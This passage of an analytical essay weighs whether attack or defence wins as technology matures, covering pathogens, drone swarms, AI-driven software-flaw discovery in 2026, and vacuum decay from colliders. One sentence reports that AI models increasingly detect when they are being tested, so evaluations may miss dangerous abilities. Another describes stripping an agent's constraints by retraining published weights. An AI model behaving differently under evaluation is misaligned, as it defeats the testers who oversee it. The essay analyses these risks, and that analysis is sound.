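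They find the same pattern for software flaws that an attacker discovers and the defender does not. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side searches at random. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect to have nine that the defender missed. That expected number rises to 25 if each finds 50, then falls to nine if each finds 90 and to zero if both find all of them. This assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. The defender does better if both use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws.

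Missile attacks on a warship probably have no such turning point. Suppose the ship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. About one missile in 100 gets past both, so an attack with 100 missiles scores about one hit and an attack with 10,000 scores about 100, even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. The ship could prevent this only by firing enough interceptors to block every path, but at that density they would get in one another's way. But defending drones could hover and coordinate, so Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible, though far from certain, that large enough swarms would eventually favour the defender.

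In Garfinkel and Dafoe's general account, defence wins at high levels of investment if full protection at any point defeats an attack there and the defender can invest enough to fully protect every point. Easily made nuclear weapons might not meet the first condition, since there may be no way to protect a city from an explosion inside it. The second condition is hard to meet when the method of attack is unfamiliar, because defenders cannot protect a point they do not know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and terrorism for future work, so their results don't show whether defence would win in the cases that matter most here. The results do give a reason not to extrapolate from early experience, because if AI greatly increased what both sides could invest, the attacker's advantage might grow for a while and then disappear.

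### How many attacks to expect

For technologies that small groups can use, a simple model gives a sense of scale:

expected successful attacks = people with access × share willing × chance of success

Bostrom's figure of one willing person in a million amounts to 8,000 people worldwide. The table keeps that share fixed and varies the other two factors, assuming that each willing person makes one independent attempt. The chance of at least one success is then about 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of successes.

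| People with access | Chance of success | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 100% | 8,000 | practically certain |
| 8 billion | 10% | 800 | practically certain |
| 8 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 10 million | 10% | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.001 | 0.1% |

How bad these numbers are depends on the weapon. Civilisation would probably not be devastated by the ruin of one city, but it would be by the ruin of eight hundred. For a pathogen that could end civilisation after a single release, the last column is the chance of catastrophe. If everyone had access to such a pathogen, "reliably" stopping attacks would mean letting through no more than about one attempt in 800,000, which is what it would take to keep that chance below 1%.

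The share of people willing to attack is the least certain number. Bostrom notes that far fewer people would use nuclear weapons than take part in malicious hacking, and presumably fewer still would knowingly kill everyone. But even if the share were a thousand times smaller, eight people would remain. If each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would still be 55%.

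The model also multiplies the factors as if they were unrelated. If skilled people are less likely than others to want mass death, as Amodei thinks, the true number is lower than the model's while the technology still demands skill. That protection weakens as the technology gets easier to use. Access to AI has widened quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to a given accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same progress gives the biggest developers stronger models, which they could use for defence, so the chance of a successful attack might fall as access grows. But Pilz and his co-authors warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so much that even superior models would not protect against weaker ones.

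### Changing people's motives

Bostrom's figure of a 5 or 10% cut in risk from halving the apocalyptic residual is a case of a general formula. If n attackers would succeed, and the number needed is spread evenly over k orders of magnitude, from 1 to 10^k, the chance that n are enough is log₁₀(n)/k. Halving n lowers it by

log₁₀(2)/k ≈ 0.30/k.

For k = 4, which covers a range from one attacker to 10,000, the reduction is about 7.5 percentage points. For example, with 8,000 successful attackers, the chance of devastation falls from 98% to 90%.

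Halving lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points wherever n lies in the range, but the share of the risk it removes varies. With 80 successful attackers, halving lowers the chance from 48% to 40%, or by about a sixth. Bostrom's percentages are therefore most accurate when the existing attackers would almost certainly be enough. The effect can also be smaller than he suggests. He illustrates his assumption with a technology that might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, and so on up to everyone. Even at a million each, 1,200 attackers could kill 15% of humanity, so cutting their number from 8,000 to 4,000 would not lower that risk.

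Halving the share of people willing to attack works much better when attackers are very rare. In the last row of the table, where only 10,000 people have access, the expected number of successful attacks is far below one, so halving the share willing halves the chance of an attack. This supports Bostrom's view that screening can help in the first years after a discovery, when perhaps only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it. He hopes the delay would give others time to prepare a more lasting solution.

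In the derivation, halving access or the chance of success has exactly the same effect as halving the share of people willing to attack. The case against relying on motives therefore has to be that the other factors can fall much further. Restricting a technology from eight billion people to 10,000 cuts access by a factor of 800,000. Changing motives would achieve as much only if the share of people willing to attack fell from one in a million to one in 800 billion, which in practice means nobody. Bostrom finds it hard to imagine this without radically re-engineering human nature across the world.

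Better motives would do more to prevent a war between great powers than to prevent mass murder, since making a handful of governments more peaceable is easier than converting almost every would-be mass murderer. For harms that build up from billions of small selfish acts, the benefit is again limited. If people who would now act harmfully to save 1% of their income became willing to do so only to save 2%, that would prevent disaster only where the saving was between 1% and 2%.

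### Why threats of punishment are not enough

A threat deters someone when the punishment they expect outweighs what they hope to gain. Bostrom's list of reasons for destroying a city includes extortion, revenge, ideological hatred, delusion and curiosity. Threats would work on some people with these motives, such as an extortionist, who has to survive to collect the money. A greater chance of execution would not deter someone who has already accepted death, and Bostrom concludes that deterrence would be inadequate even if the authorities were certain to catch every attacker. His figure of one in a million refers to people whom threats cannot deter, so harsher penalties would not reduce it.

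Nuclear deterrence has less of this weakness, because governments have cities and populations to lose. A group whose members are ready to die might still have something to lose, such as its followers or its cause. But the threat of retaliation can't deter someone who wants everyone dead, or someone who sets off a catastrophe by mistake. Strong defences could discourage even suicidal attackers, who may not want to die for nothing, but an attacker with an offence-dominant technology has good reason to expect success.

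### AI agents as actors

After transformative AI, many of the actors might not be human. If every AI agent reliably refused to take part in mass destruction, these agents would not add to the number of willing attackers. They might also reduce access to the means of attack, because a human attacker who depended on AI for the difficult steps would get no help.

The constraints would also have to survive tampering. Corsi and colleagues count ease of modification among the factors that decide whether an AI system threatens or protects society, since people who have a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can retrain it for harmful purposes. Pilz and colleagues point out that nobody can take the weights back once a developer has published them. A single member of the apocalyptic residual could then remove the constraints from one agent and make thousands of copies as willing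 to attack as their owner, so the rarity of such motives among humans would no longer keep the number of attackers small.

Even without tampering, having many agents could reduce safety. If a trillion agents existed and one in a million were willing, there would be a million willing agents, 125 times the human figure. However, copies of the same system would probably fail together. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all trillion share a flaw that makes 1% of them willing. The expected number of willing agents is 100 million, but there is a 99% chance that there are none. With 500 separately built systems, each with its own 1% chance of such a flaw, at least one would almost certainly have it.

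The number of actors willing to attack could fall below today's if there are only a few well-tested AI systems, or rise far above it if anyone can build or alter an agent. Firm constraints on agents would reduce that number only if someone could also prevent people from making agents without them.

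## Whether defence catches up as technology matures

Even a large number of willing attackers would pose no lasting danger if defence eventually became good enough to stop them. The argument for lasting danger therefore needs its second premise, that attack keeps its advantage for some technologies even at technological maturity. Nobody has observed a technologically mature civilisation, so people have to judge this premise by general reasoning and from the technologies they know about.

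Three general claims, each partly right, support the view that offence keeps its advantage as technology matures: an attacker needs only one gap in the defences, weapons that copy themselves outpace cures, and ordered things are easier to break than to protect.

### Is one gap enough?

Suppose a defender has to close 1,000 gaps and has a 99% chance of closing each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of closing all of them is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. An attacker who can search all the gaps will almost certainly find a way in.

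The odds favour the defender, however, when an attack has to get through several defences in turn. If each of six independent layers stops 90% of attempts, only one attempt in a million gets through them all. That is better than the one in 800,000 needed to keep the risk below 1% if everyone had access to a pathogen that could end civilisation. But this calculation assumes the layers are independent, and a skilled attacker would look for a method that defeats several at once. If whatever gets past one layer gets past them all, one attempt in ten still succeeds.

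An attacker who wants to kill everyone fails if even one community large enough to recover survives. If a civilisation had 1,000 well-separated refuges, and an attack had a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all would be about one in 23,000. Refuges help only against extinction, since billions of people could still die. They also fail against anything that reaches every refuge, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light.

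### Pathogens and mirror life

The Black Death killed between a third and half of the people in Europe. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an engineered pathogen could spread faster, resist treatment, lie dormant for longer and kill almost everyone it infected. They think a single release could kill most people on Earth without very substantial preparations. A cure might well come too late, partly because institutions may not speed up along with technology. As an example, they note that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after its trial results were announced.

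Defenders can stop an epidemic without a cure. If each infected person would infect R others, and barriers block a fraction b of those infections, each person infects R(1 − b) others. The outbreak shrinks when this number is below one, or equivalently when b is greater than 1 − 1/R. Barriers therefore have to block more than two-thirds of infections for an R of 3, and more than 93% for an R of 15, roughly that of measles.

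MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend measures including stockpiles of protective equipment, systems for tracking new pathogens, and indoor lamps that emit far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that kills microbes. Defenders can install these without knowing which pathogen is coming. A civilisation with good enough barriers already in place would not have to develop a cure before the pathogen spread. But the barriers would have to work in homes as well as in offices and airports, year after year, including against pathogens designed to get past them.

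Mirror bacteria are a harder case, because natural immune systems have little ability to fight them. Heat, filters and ultraviolet light should still work, since they don't depend on the handedness of a microbe's molecules. But they protect only enclosed spaces, and nobody could sterilise the soil and the oceans. If the worst fears about mirror life are correct, people might survive in sealed buildings with indoor farms while most other life on Earth died. A mature civilisation could perhaps sustain this way of living. It might also design organisms that prey on mirror bacteria, though it is unclear whether these could rid a whole planet of them.

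Recent evidence about AI and biology concerns access to weapons more than defence against them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies released AI models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than a finding that the models would help. However, they warn that models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. If AI does help novices, more people will have access to biological weapons, but that does not settle whether a well-prepared civilisation could contain what they made.

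### Machines that copy themselves

Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some form of it must be possible, because living cells already build proteins this way. They think it could in theory produce machines that copy themselves rapidly and have no natural predators.

Fruit flies can double their total mass in under a week, and duckweed, a floating plant, can do so in under 48 hours. These figures have been cited to suggest how fast industry might one day grow, but they also give an idea of how fast a self-copying weapon might spread. If it doubled every two days and nothing slowed it down, one gram would become a billion tonnes in about 100 days. Defenders who noticed it at one tonne would have about 60 days before it reached that size.

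Defenders could build self-copying machines too, and could start with far more of them. If both sides' machines doubled at the same pace, the attacker's would never catch up. If the defenders started with a million times as many, but theirs doubled every three days and the attacker's every two, the attacker's would overtake them after about 120 days. The defenders would have to find and destroy the attacker's machines before then. At technological maturity both sides might have access to the best possible designs, which would narrow any difference in copying speed, but the defenders' machines may always copy themselves a little more slowly because they also have to find and destroy the attacker's.

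This defence works only if the machines are already in place wherever an attack might begin. A civilisation that relied on it would have a permanent armed force everywhere, and somebody would have to control that force.

### Breaking and repairing

The idea that breaking is easier than protecting has some basis in physics. The matter in a city could be arranged in vastly more useless ways than useful ones, so a random change is more likely to do harm than good. But order can still last. Living things have maintained theirs for billions of years by repairing and reproducing themselves, using a steady supply of energy. A library can burn down, but its contents survive if there are copies elsewhere. Order is most fragile when it exists in only one place, or when an attack destroys it everywhere faster than anyone can repair it.

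Drones cannot easily do this, because they have to reach each victim separately. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it is currently much cheaper to build and operate a swarm than to protect against one, and that drones may therefore favour attack as they become more widely used. They cite Garfinkel and Dafoe for this, but Garfinkel and Dafoe found it plausible that large enough swarms would eventually favour the defender. A drone doesn't multiply inside its victims, so killing ten times as many people takes roughly ten times as many drones, and even a simple wall stops an insect-sized one. A small group could still become dangerous if automated factories made billions of drones cheap.

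Industrial growth could also enlarge nuclear arsenals. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. They think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely even after a full-scale war with today's weapons, but much more likely if arsenals become orders of magnitude larger. A richer world could also spend more on defence, but this would help little if, as Bostrom suggests, there is no protection against a nuclear explosion.

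### Software flaws in 2026

AI has already transformed the search for software flaws, which can help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the beginning of 2025, and over 85% in 2026. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws publicly disclosed that year passed 100,000 on 13 November 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a total of 48,150 for all of 2025, and quotes Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck, who says AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the flood of disclosures.

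Attackers have so far used only a small fraction of these flaws. VulnCheck's usual figure is 1.4%. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) calculated it by dividing the 495 flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of the year by the number of flaws published in the same period. Some of the 495 were published earlier, and attackers may yet exploit many of the new ones, so 1.4% is not the share of 2026's flaws that will ever be used. Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, so these flaws were no more likely than average to be exploited.

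Other counts also show exploitation growing more slowly than discovery. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Talos, Cisco's threat research unit, and Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports figures from Google.

| Source | Period | Published flaws | Flaws newly known to be exploited |
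|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity | First half of 2026, compared with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Hinton | Year on year, to October 2026 | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Greig | January to August 2026 | Monthly number doubled | 141, compared with 127 in all of 2025 |

The number of exploited flaws is still rising. Cornelißen puts VulnCheck's total at 1,363 by mid-November. If VulnCheck counted these the same way as Garrity's 495, the monthly number more than doubled after June. Garrity also found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a repair, which reveals the flaw. This means a published repair can help attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it.

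Defenders have found repairing flaws much harder than finding them. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic and its partners use the company's Mythos model to search important software for flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, of which only 217, or 0.6%, were marked as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, thinks this comparison is too harsh, and notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. By Anthropic's own figures, it had reported only 5,087 of the findings to the software's maintainers, who had published repairs for 629, or about 12%. Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human work of checking what the AI finds. Hendrix and Faler list a week of outages at organisations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration,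 which suggest that rushed repairs are also breaking things.

Most of the surge in reported software flaws could be temporary. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that Microsoft published 1,415 security advisories in October, up from an average of about 100 a month before June. Hinton says that attackers had exploited only one of the October flaws, and that Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. That forecast matches Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which thorough searching eventually favours the defender.

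However, the model leaves out the new code that programmers and AI systems write every day. If they add 1,000 exploitable flaws a month, and defenders take three months on average to find and repair each one, about 3,000 will be open at any time. AI could reduce both the rate of new flaws and the time taken to find and repair them. Mathematical proof could go further. In 2009, researchers proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. A mature civilisation might do the same for nearly all its software. But a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify, and attackers could still trick or bribe the system's users.

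Software is one of the fields where defence is more likely to win eventually, but a single year's record can't confirm this. Garrity himself thinks it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up with discovery, since attackers often take months or years to use a flaw. Equally, if attackers had done far better in 2026, defenders might still have overtaken them a decade later. Even a complete victory for defence in software would be weak evidence about biology, because nobody can repair millions of immune systems within hours, as a company can with computers.

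### Carl Shulman's seven reasons

In reply to *The discount rate is not zero*, Shulman posted his full list of seven reasons for expecting risk to fall, which the EA Forum reproduces. The reasons differ in how much surveillance or central control they would need.

| Reason | Danger it addresses | Surveillance or central control needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth and technology make civilisation immune to natural disasters | Natural disasters | None |
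| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation | Biological threats | Little, if sensors look only for microbes |
| Advanced technology protects neutral countries from nuclear winter | Side effects of other countries' wars | None |
| Cheap local production | Broken supply chains | None for recovery, but perhaps a lot to stop people making weapons |
| Space settlement | Local disasters | None |
| Aligned AI, meaning AI that has the goals its developers intend, blocks threats | Misaligned AI "and many other things" | Probably a lot |
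| Stable policies, such as treaties that AI police enforce | Weapons of mass destruction | A lot |

Local production makes civilisation more resilient, but a machine that can make almost anything in a village could presumably make weapons there too, unless someone restricts what it can build. Wide access to such machines would raise the number of possible attackers.

Detecting pathogens could be much less intrusive. Sensors could test air and sewage, and filters could remove pathogens from the air, without identifying anyone. But someone would have to make sure that nearly every building had them. To do this, a government would need more power than many governments have now, though far less than it would need to watch everyone all the time.

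The items that need little control each deal with a particular kind of danger. Against weapons that nobody has yet imagined, the list relies mainly on AI, and here it implicitly assumes control. An AI system can block an attack only if it can detect the attack or the preparations for it and has the power to intervene. A system that must do this everywhere, without fail, starts to resemble the AI police in the last item. Shulman may well be right that this would work, but it would be a way of controlling the actors, so it would not refute the second premise.

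Defending successfully against the known threats would not refute the premise. Suppose 20 technologies could end civilisation, and each has an independent 5% chance of having no defence even at maturity. The chance that at least one has no defence is then about 64%. These numbers are invented, and the chances may not be independent, because AI enforcement might work against all 20 technologies or against none.

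Shulman also expects the world to end up in some stable situation, "bouncing around until it does". This is reasonable, since unstable arrangements don't last, but the stable situation could be extinction or a permanent tyranny. If each century brought a 10% chance of settling into permanent safety and a 1% chance of existential catastrophe, safety would come first 91% of the time. If both chances were 1%, it would come first only half the time.

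Still, his optimism matters even if it is uncertain. If civilisation has an even chance of reaching a state in which risk is practically zero, its chance of lasting a million years is about 50%, even if it is sure to be destroyed otherwise. Someone who thinks a very long future is practically impossible has to be almost certain that no such state is attainable. The evidence about known technologies doesn't justify that much confidence.

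### Developing defences first

Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for trying to influence the order of inventions by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. This can help even if people eventually invent everything possible, because a vaccine that arrives before the disease is much more useful than one that arrives ten years after it. Nielsen's example of a city with fire brigades illustrates the same point.

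The risk from a new weapon can depend heavily on when a defence arrives. Suppose the weapon creates a 10% yearly rate of catastrophe until a defence exists. If the defence takes 20 years, the chance of catastrophe before it arrives is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. If it takes two years, the chance is 18%. If the defence is ready before the weapon, there is no dangerous period.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related programme, defensive acceleration (d/acc), in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that make attacks harder, such as better ventilation against airborne disease and more secure software, and he prefers ones that do not concentrate power. This preference makes the programme an attractive alternative to surveillance, because people can use an air filter or a secure computer without submitting to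 a central authority, and both still work if the government changes.

A defensive technology can make the world more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a country that develops effective missile defence. It could then launch a nuclear first strike without fearing retaliation, and a rival that expected this might attack before the system was ready. The danger comes from one side having the defence before the other, so sharing it with everyone might avoid the problem, but governments rarely share their best military technology with their enemies.

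It is hard to prepare a specific defence against an unknown invention. General protections are more promising: barriers that work against most pathogens, refuges, spare production capacity, and software with fewer flaws. They would help against many dangers, including ones nobody has predicted, and would be worth having even if the vulnerable world hypothesis were false.

But Bostrom concedes that even developing technologies in the best possible order cannot solve a permanent vulnerability, because there is no protective technology to develop first. Delaying the dangerous invention by a century would keep people safe from it for that long and give them more time to improve their institutions. Once it arrived, if the chance of catastrophe were 10% a year, people would have less than a 1% chance of surviving the next 50 years unless they found a way to stop one another from using it.

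## Vacuum decay and other accidents in physics

Vacuum decay is the most extreme accident that physicists have studied. It is a spreading change in empty space that no refuge could survive, and nobody could develop a countermeasure or rebuild afterwards. If people could trigger it, the world would be permanently vulnerable.

### How empty space could decay

Physicists describe the world using fields, which have a value at every point in space, much as temperature has a value at every point in a room. The Higgs field has the same non-zero value throughout empty space, and this value gives particles such as the electron their mass. Changing the value would change the energy of space. A graph of this energy against the field's value has hills and valleys, and the field stays at the bottom of one valley because any small change would take energy.

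The present vacuum may be metastable, meaning that it can last a very long time even though a state of lower energy exists. A ball in a hollow high on a mountainside is in a similar position, except that the ball needs a push to get over the rim. A quantum field has a very small chance of crossing the energy barrier without enough energy to go over it, which physicists call tunnelling. This would happen first in one tiny region, creating a bubble of new vacuum inside the old.

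Most such bubbles would vanish. Converting space to the new vacuum releases an energy ΔV for each unit of volume. But inside the bubble's wall the field has in-between values, up on the hill, so the wall costs an energy σ for each unit of area. If the wall is thin, a bubble of radius R at rest has the energy

E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ΔV.

In a small bubble the cost of the surface outweighs the gain from the volume. Growing would take energy, so the bubble shrinks. The volume increases faster than the surface, however, and beyond a certain size growing releases energy. This critical radius is where E(R) peaks. Setting the slope, 8πRσ − 4πR²ΔV, to zero gives

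R = 2σ/ΔV.

A bubble that tunnels out of empty space must have zero total energy, because energy is conserved. Strumia shows in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023) that it therefore appears with a radius of 3σ/ΔV, already past the critical size, where σ is the surface tension of the bubble wall and ΔV is the difference in energy density between the outside and the inside. The released energy then accelerates the wall outwards towards the speed of light. Inside, most known particles would become extremely heavy, so atoms as we know them could not exist.

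In 1980 Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia added gravity to the calculation, in a paper that *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* lists as the classic work on the subject. They found that gravity can prevent some vacuums from decaying, and that the space inside a bubble may collapse. The collapse would not save anyone outside, since, according to Strumia, a black hole could form inside the bubble while the wall continued outwards at the speed of light.

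The thin-wall formula is accurate only when the two valleys are almost equally deep. For the Higgs field, the second valley may be far deeper, so physicists have to calculate the bubble numerically, but the same trade-off between surface energy and volume energy applies.

### What the measured masses imply

Whether the Higgs field has a lower-energy state than its present one depends mainly on the masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark, the heaviest known particle. Physicists measure these masses and use the Standard Model, the established theory of particles, to calculate the field's energy at values far beyond any experiment. They express both masses and field values in GeV (a proton's mass is about 1 GeV).

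Baer and Barger's *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) puts the start of the downward slope near 10^10 GeV and reports that the vacuum is completely stable only if the top quark's mass is below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the measured mass as 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV. That is 0.87 GeV above the threshold, about as large as the two uncertainties combined, so these figures are only weak evidence for metastability.

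Another way of measuring the top quark's mass makes the evidence against stability look stronger. *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond* (2024) finds that one average of the measured masses is less than two standard deviations from stability, while a more precise average, 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV, is about three away. But the more precise figure comes from matching data to simulations, and physicists are unsure how the mass in a simulation corresponds to the mass in the theory. Baer and Barger expect a future electron–positron collider to measure the mass to within a few hundredths of a GeV, which should largely settle the question.

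Even if the vacuum is metastable, the risk of it decaying spontaneously is negligible. *The cosmological constant and scale hierarchies with emergent gauge symmetries* (2024) gives its lifetime as about 10^600 years, compared with about 10^10 years for the current age of the universe. With that lifetime, the chance of decay in any one century would be about one in 10^598.

The exact lifetime is very uncertain. As *Functional Determinants for False Vacuum Decay* (2025) explains, physicists write the decay rate as A·e^(−S), where S measures how hard it is to tunnel through the hill. Because S is in the exponent, a small change in the measured masses can change the lifetime by many orders of magnitude, though even an estimate that was a hundred orders of magnitude too long would still leave 10^500 years. Corrections to A matter much less. *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak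 vacuum stability* (2024) corrects an earlier case of double counting. This correction shortens the predicted lifetime slightly but leaves it far longer than the age of the universe.

These calculations assume that no undiscovered particles affect the Higgs field between the energies of today's colliders and 10^10 GeV, which is about a million times higher. Such particles could make the vacuum more stable or less.

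### Cosmic rays as a test of colliders

A particle collider might start a vacuum decay that would otherwise take 10^600 years. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that similar collisions happen naturally when cosmic rays (fast particles from space) hit one another. If one of these collisions had created a growing bubble of decayed vacuum anywhere from which light has had time to reach us, the bubble would have reached us too.

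*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000) updated this argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an American machine that collides gold nuclei. By its calculation, about 10^47 collisions between iron nuclei have already taken place at RHIC's energies or above. RHIC was due to produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in its lifetime. Dividing RHIC's total by the natural total gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10^−36 on the chance of disaster.

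Gold and other very heavy nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are 10^10 times rarer. Counting only those collisions raises the limit to 2 × 10^−26. Nobody had measured how common such nuclei are at the highest energies, so Jaffe and colleagues had to extrapolate from lower energies. Even an error of a factor of a billion would hardly affect the conclusion.

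People also feared that RHIC might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a nucleus, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process, perhaps until it had converted the whole Earth. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to come to rest, they would have to be most stable with a negative charge, and collisions would have to be able to make them. Jaffe and colleagues consider each of these conditions unlikely. The collisions are extremely hot, which makes them unlikely to produce anything as cold and dense as a strangelet. Using a model chosen to overestimate production, Jaffe and colleagues calculate that a typical dangerous strangelet would appear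 about once in 10^46 collisions.

Observations are less reassuring about strangelets than about vacuum decay. The Moon has survived about five billion years of cosmic rays hitting its iron. But a strangelet made this way would be moving fast and might break up before it stopped, whereas a head-on collision in a collider could leave one almost at rest. Strangelets made between the stars could come to rest in newly forming stars and make them explode, so the observed number of supernovae gives a second limit on the risk. These limits depend heavily on which natural collisions are treated as comparable to those in a collider.

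| Evidence | Natural collisions that count | Limit on the chance of disaster over RHIC's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon | Iron with iron, at lower energies than RHIC's | 2 × 10^−11 |
| Survival of the Moon | Only very heavy nuclei with iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit |
| Number of supernovae | Iron with iron, at lower energies than RHIC's | 10^−21 |
| Number of supernovae | Only very heavy nuclei with each other, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^−8 |

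The supernova limits also fail if strangelets last long enough to come to rest in a collider's shielding, which takes about a ten-millionth of a second, but decay before a star can form. Jaffe and colleagues regard these worst cases as contrived but concede that no limit based entirely on observation is fully satisfactory. Their confidence rests on the theoretical arguments. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, points out further possible flaws in the observational limits but says these do not affect the theoretical arguments.

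### Survivors and the age of the Earth

The cosmic-ray argument about vacuum decay treats humanity's survival as evidence of safety. This raises the problem of observer selection, because only survivors can look back, as with the historians on dangerous planets. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, look for evidence that avoids this problem. For strangelets and black holes, they can point to other planets. Mars and Jupiter could have turned into strange matter without destroying the Earth, but they have not. Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, because nobody can see a bubble before it arrives.

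Tegmark and Bostrom use the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to limit how often vacuum decay could occur. Suppose vacuum decay destroys a region at a constant rate, on average once every τ years. The chance that the region is still intact after a time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ were one billion years, a region would be about 55 times less likely to last nine billion years than five billion, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. Using an estimate of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom calculate that if τ were below 1.1 billion years, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet as young as ours. They conclude with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once per billion years.

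They then assume that dangerous collisions happen at least a thousand times more often in nature than in colliders, which lowers the upper limit on the risk from colliders to 10^−12 a year.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent disputes both steps. He argues that an asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists, and that planets have to survive asteroids for equally long before observers evolve, whether they formed early or late. The Earth's date of formation therefore doesn't show how often asteroids destroy planets. This objection is right about most catastrophes but does not seem to apply to vacuum decay, which would prevent a planet from forming if it destroyed the region first. Kent also argues that, on Jaffe and colleagues' most cautious assumptions, natural events outnumber those in colliders by only ten to one, which would raise the limit to 10^−10 a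 year.

He also denies that a risk of 10^−12 is "reassuringly small", as Tegmark and Bostrom call it, because the catastrophe would affect everyone alive and all future generations. But a risk of 10^−12 a year adds up to about one in 10,000 over a hundred million years, so experiments that only repeat what cosmic rays do would not keep the risk per century high.

### Conditions that do not occur naturally

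These limits do not cover everything a future civilisation might do. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that become possible only with certain technologies, and *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* notes that Hut and Rees ruled out the danger only "for foreseeable human technologies".

Strumia calculates what it would take to trigger Higgs vacuum decay on purpose. If the Higgs potential peaks at a field value of 10^10 GeV, the smallest bubble that would keep growing has an energy of only about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram weight by one metre. But this energy would have to be packed into a region about three billion times smaller than a proton, as roughly a thousand overlapping Higgs bosons.

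Two colliding particles are very unlikely to produce this arrangement, even if they have enough energy. They would have to turn into about a thousand Higgs bosons moving in step, and the chance of this falls exponentially with the number of bosons, to something like e^(−1000). An earlier paper, *False Vacuum Decay Induced by Particle Collisions*, left open whether the chance might become large at high enough energies. Strumia argues that it stays tiny. In the simple thin-wall case, extra energy can reduce the exponent to no less than 16% of its original size, and for the Higgs field he expects almost no reduction. That estimate relies on simplified bubble shapes, so it is less certain than the thin-wall result.

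Strumia also estimates that fewer than e^160 cosmic-ray collisions have ever reached the relevant energies, even if many of them happen close together around exploding stars. Because each has only an e^(−1000) chance of starting a decay, we would expect none to have done so. Colliders that collide particles two at a time are therefore very unlikely to start one. But the universe's survival is no evidence that it would be safe for a thousand particles to meet at one point, which he calculates has never happened naturally at such energies.

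He considers two ways people might arrange such a meeting, and calls both speculative and unrealistic. In the first, four or more beams of electrons, all spinning the same way relative to their motion, converge on one point. Their combined field creates Higgs bosons and traps them there, and the trapped bosons stimulate the creation of more, as in a laser. In his simulations, a beam strength of 90 (in his units) produces no decay, while 100 produces a growing bubble. Because such a small difference decides the outcome, and the simulations leave out several effects, he says it would take a full calculation to find out whether the method could work.

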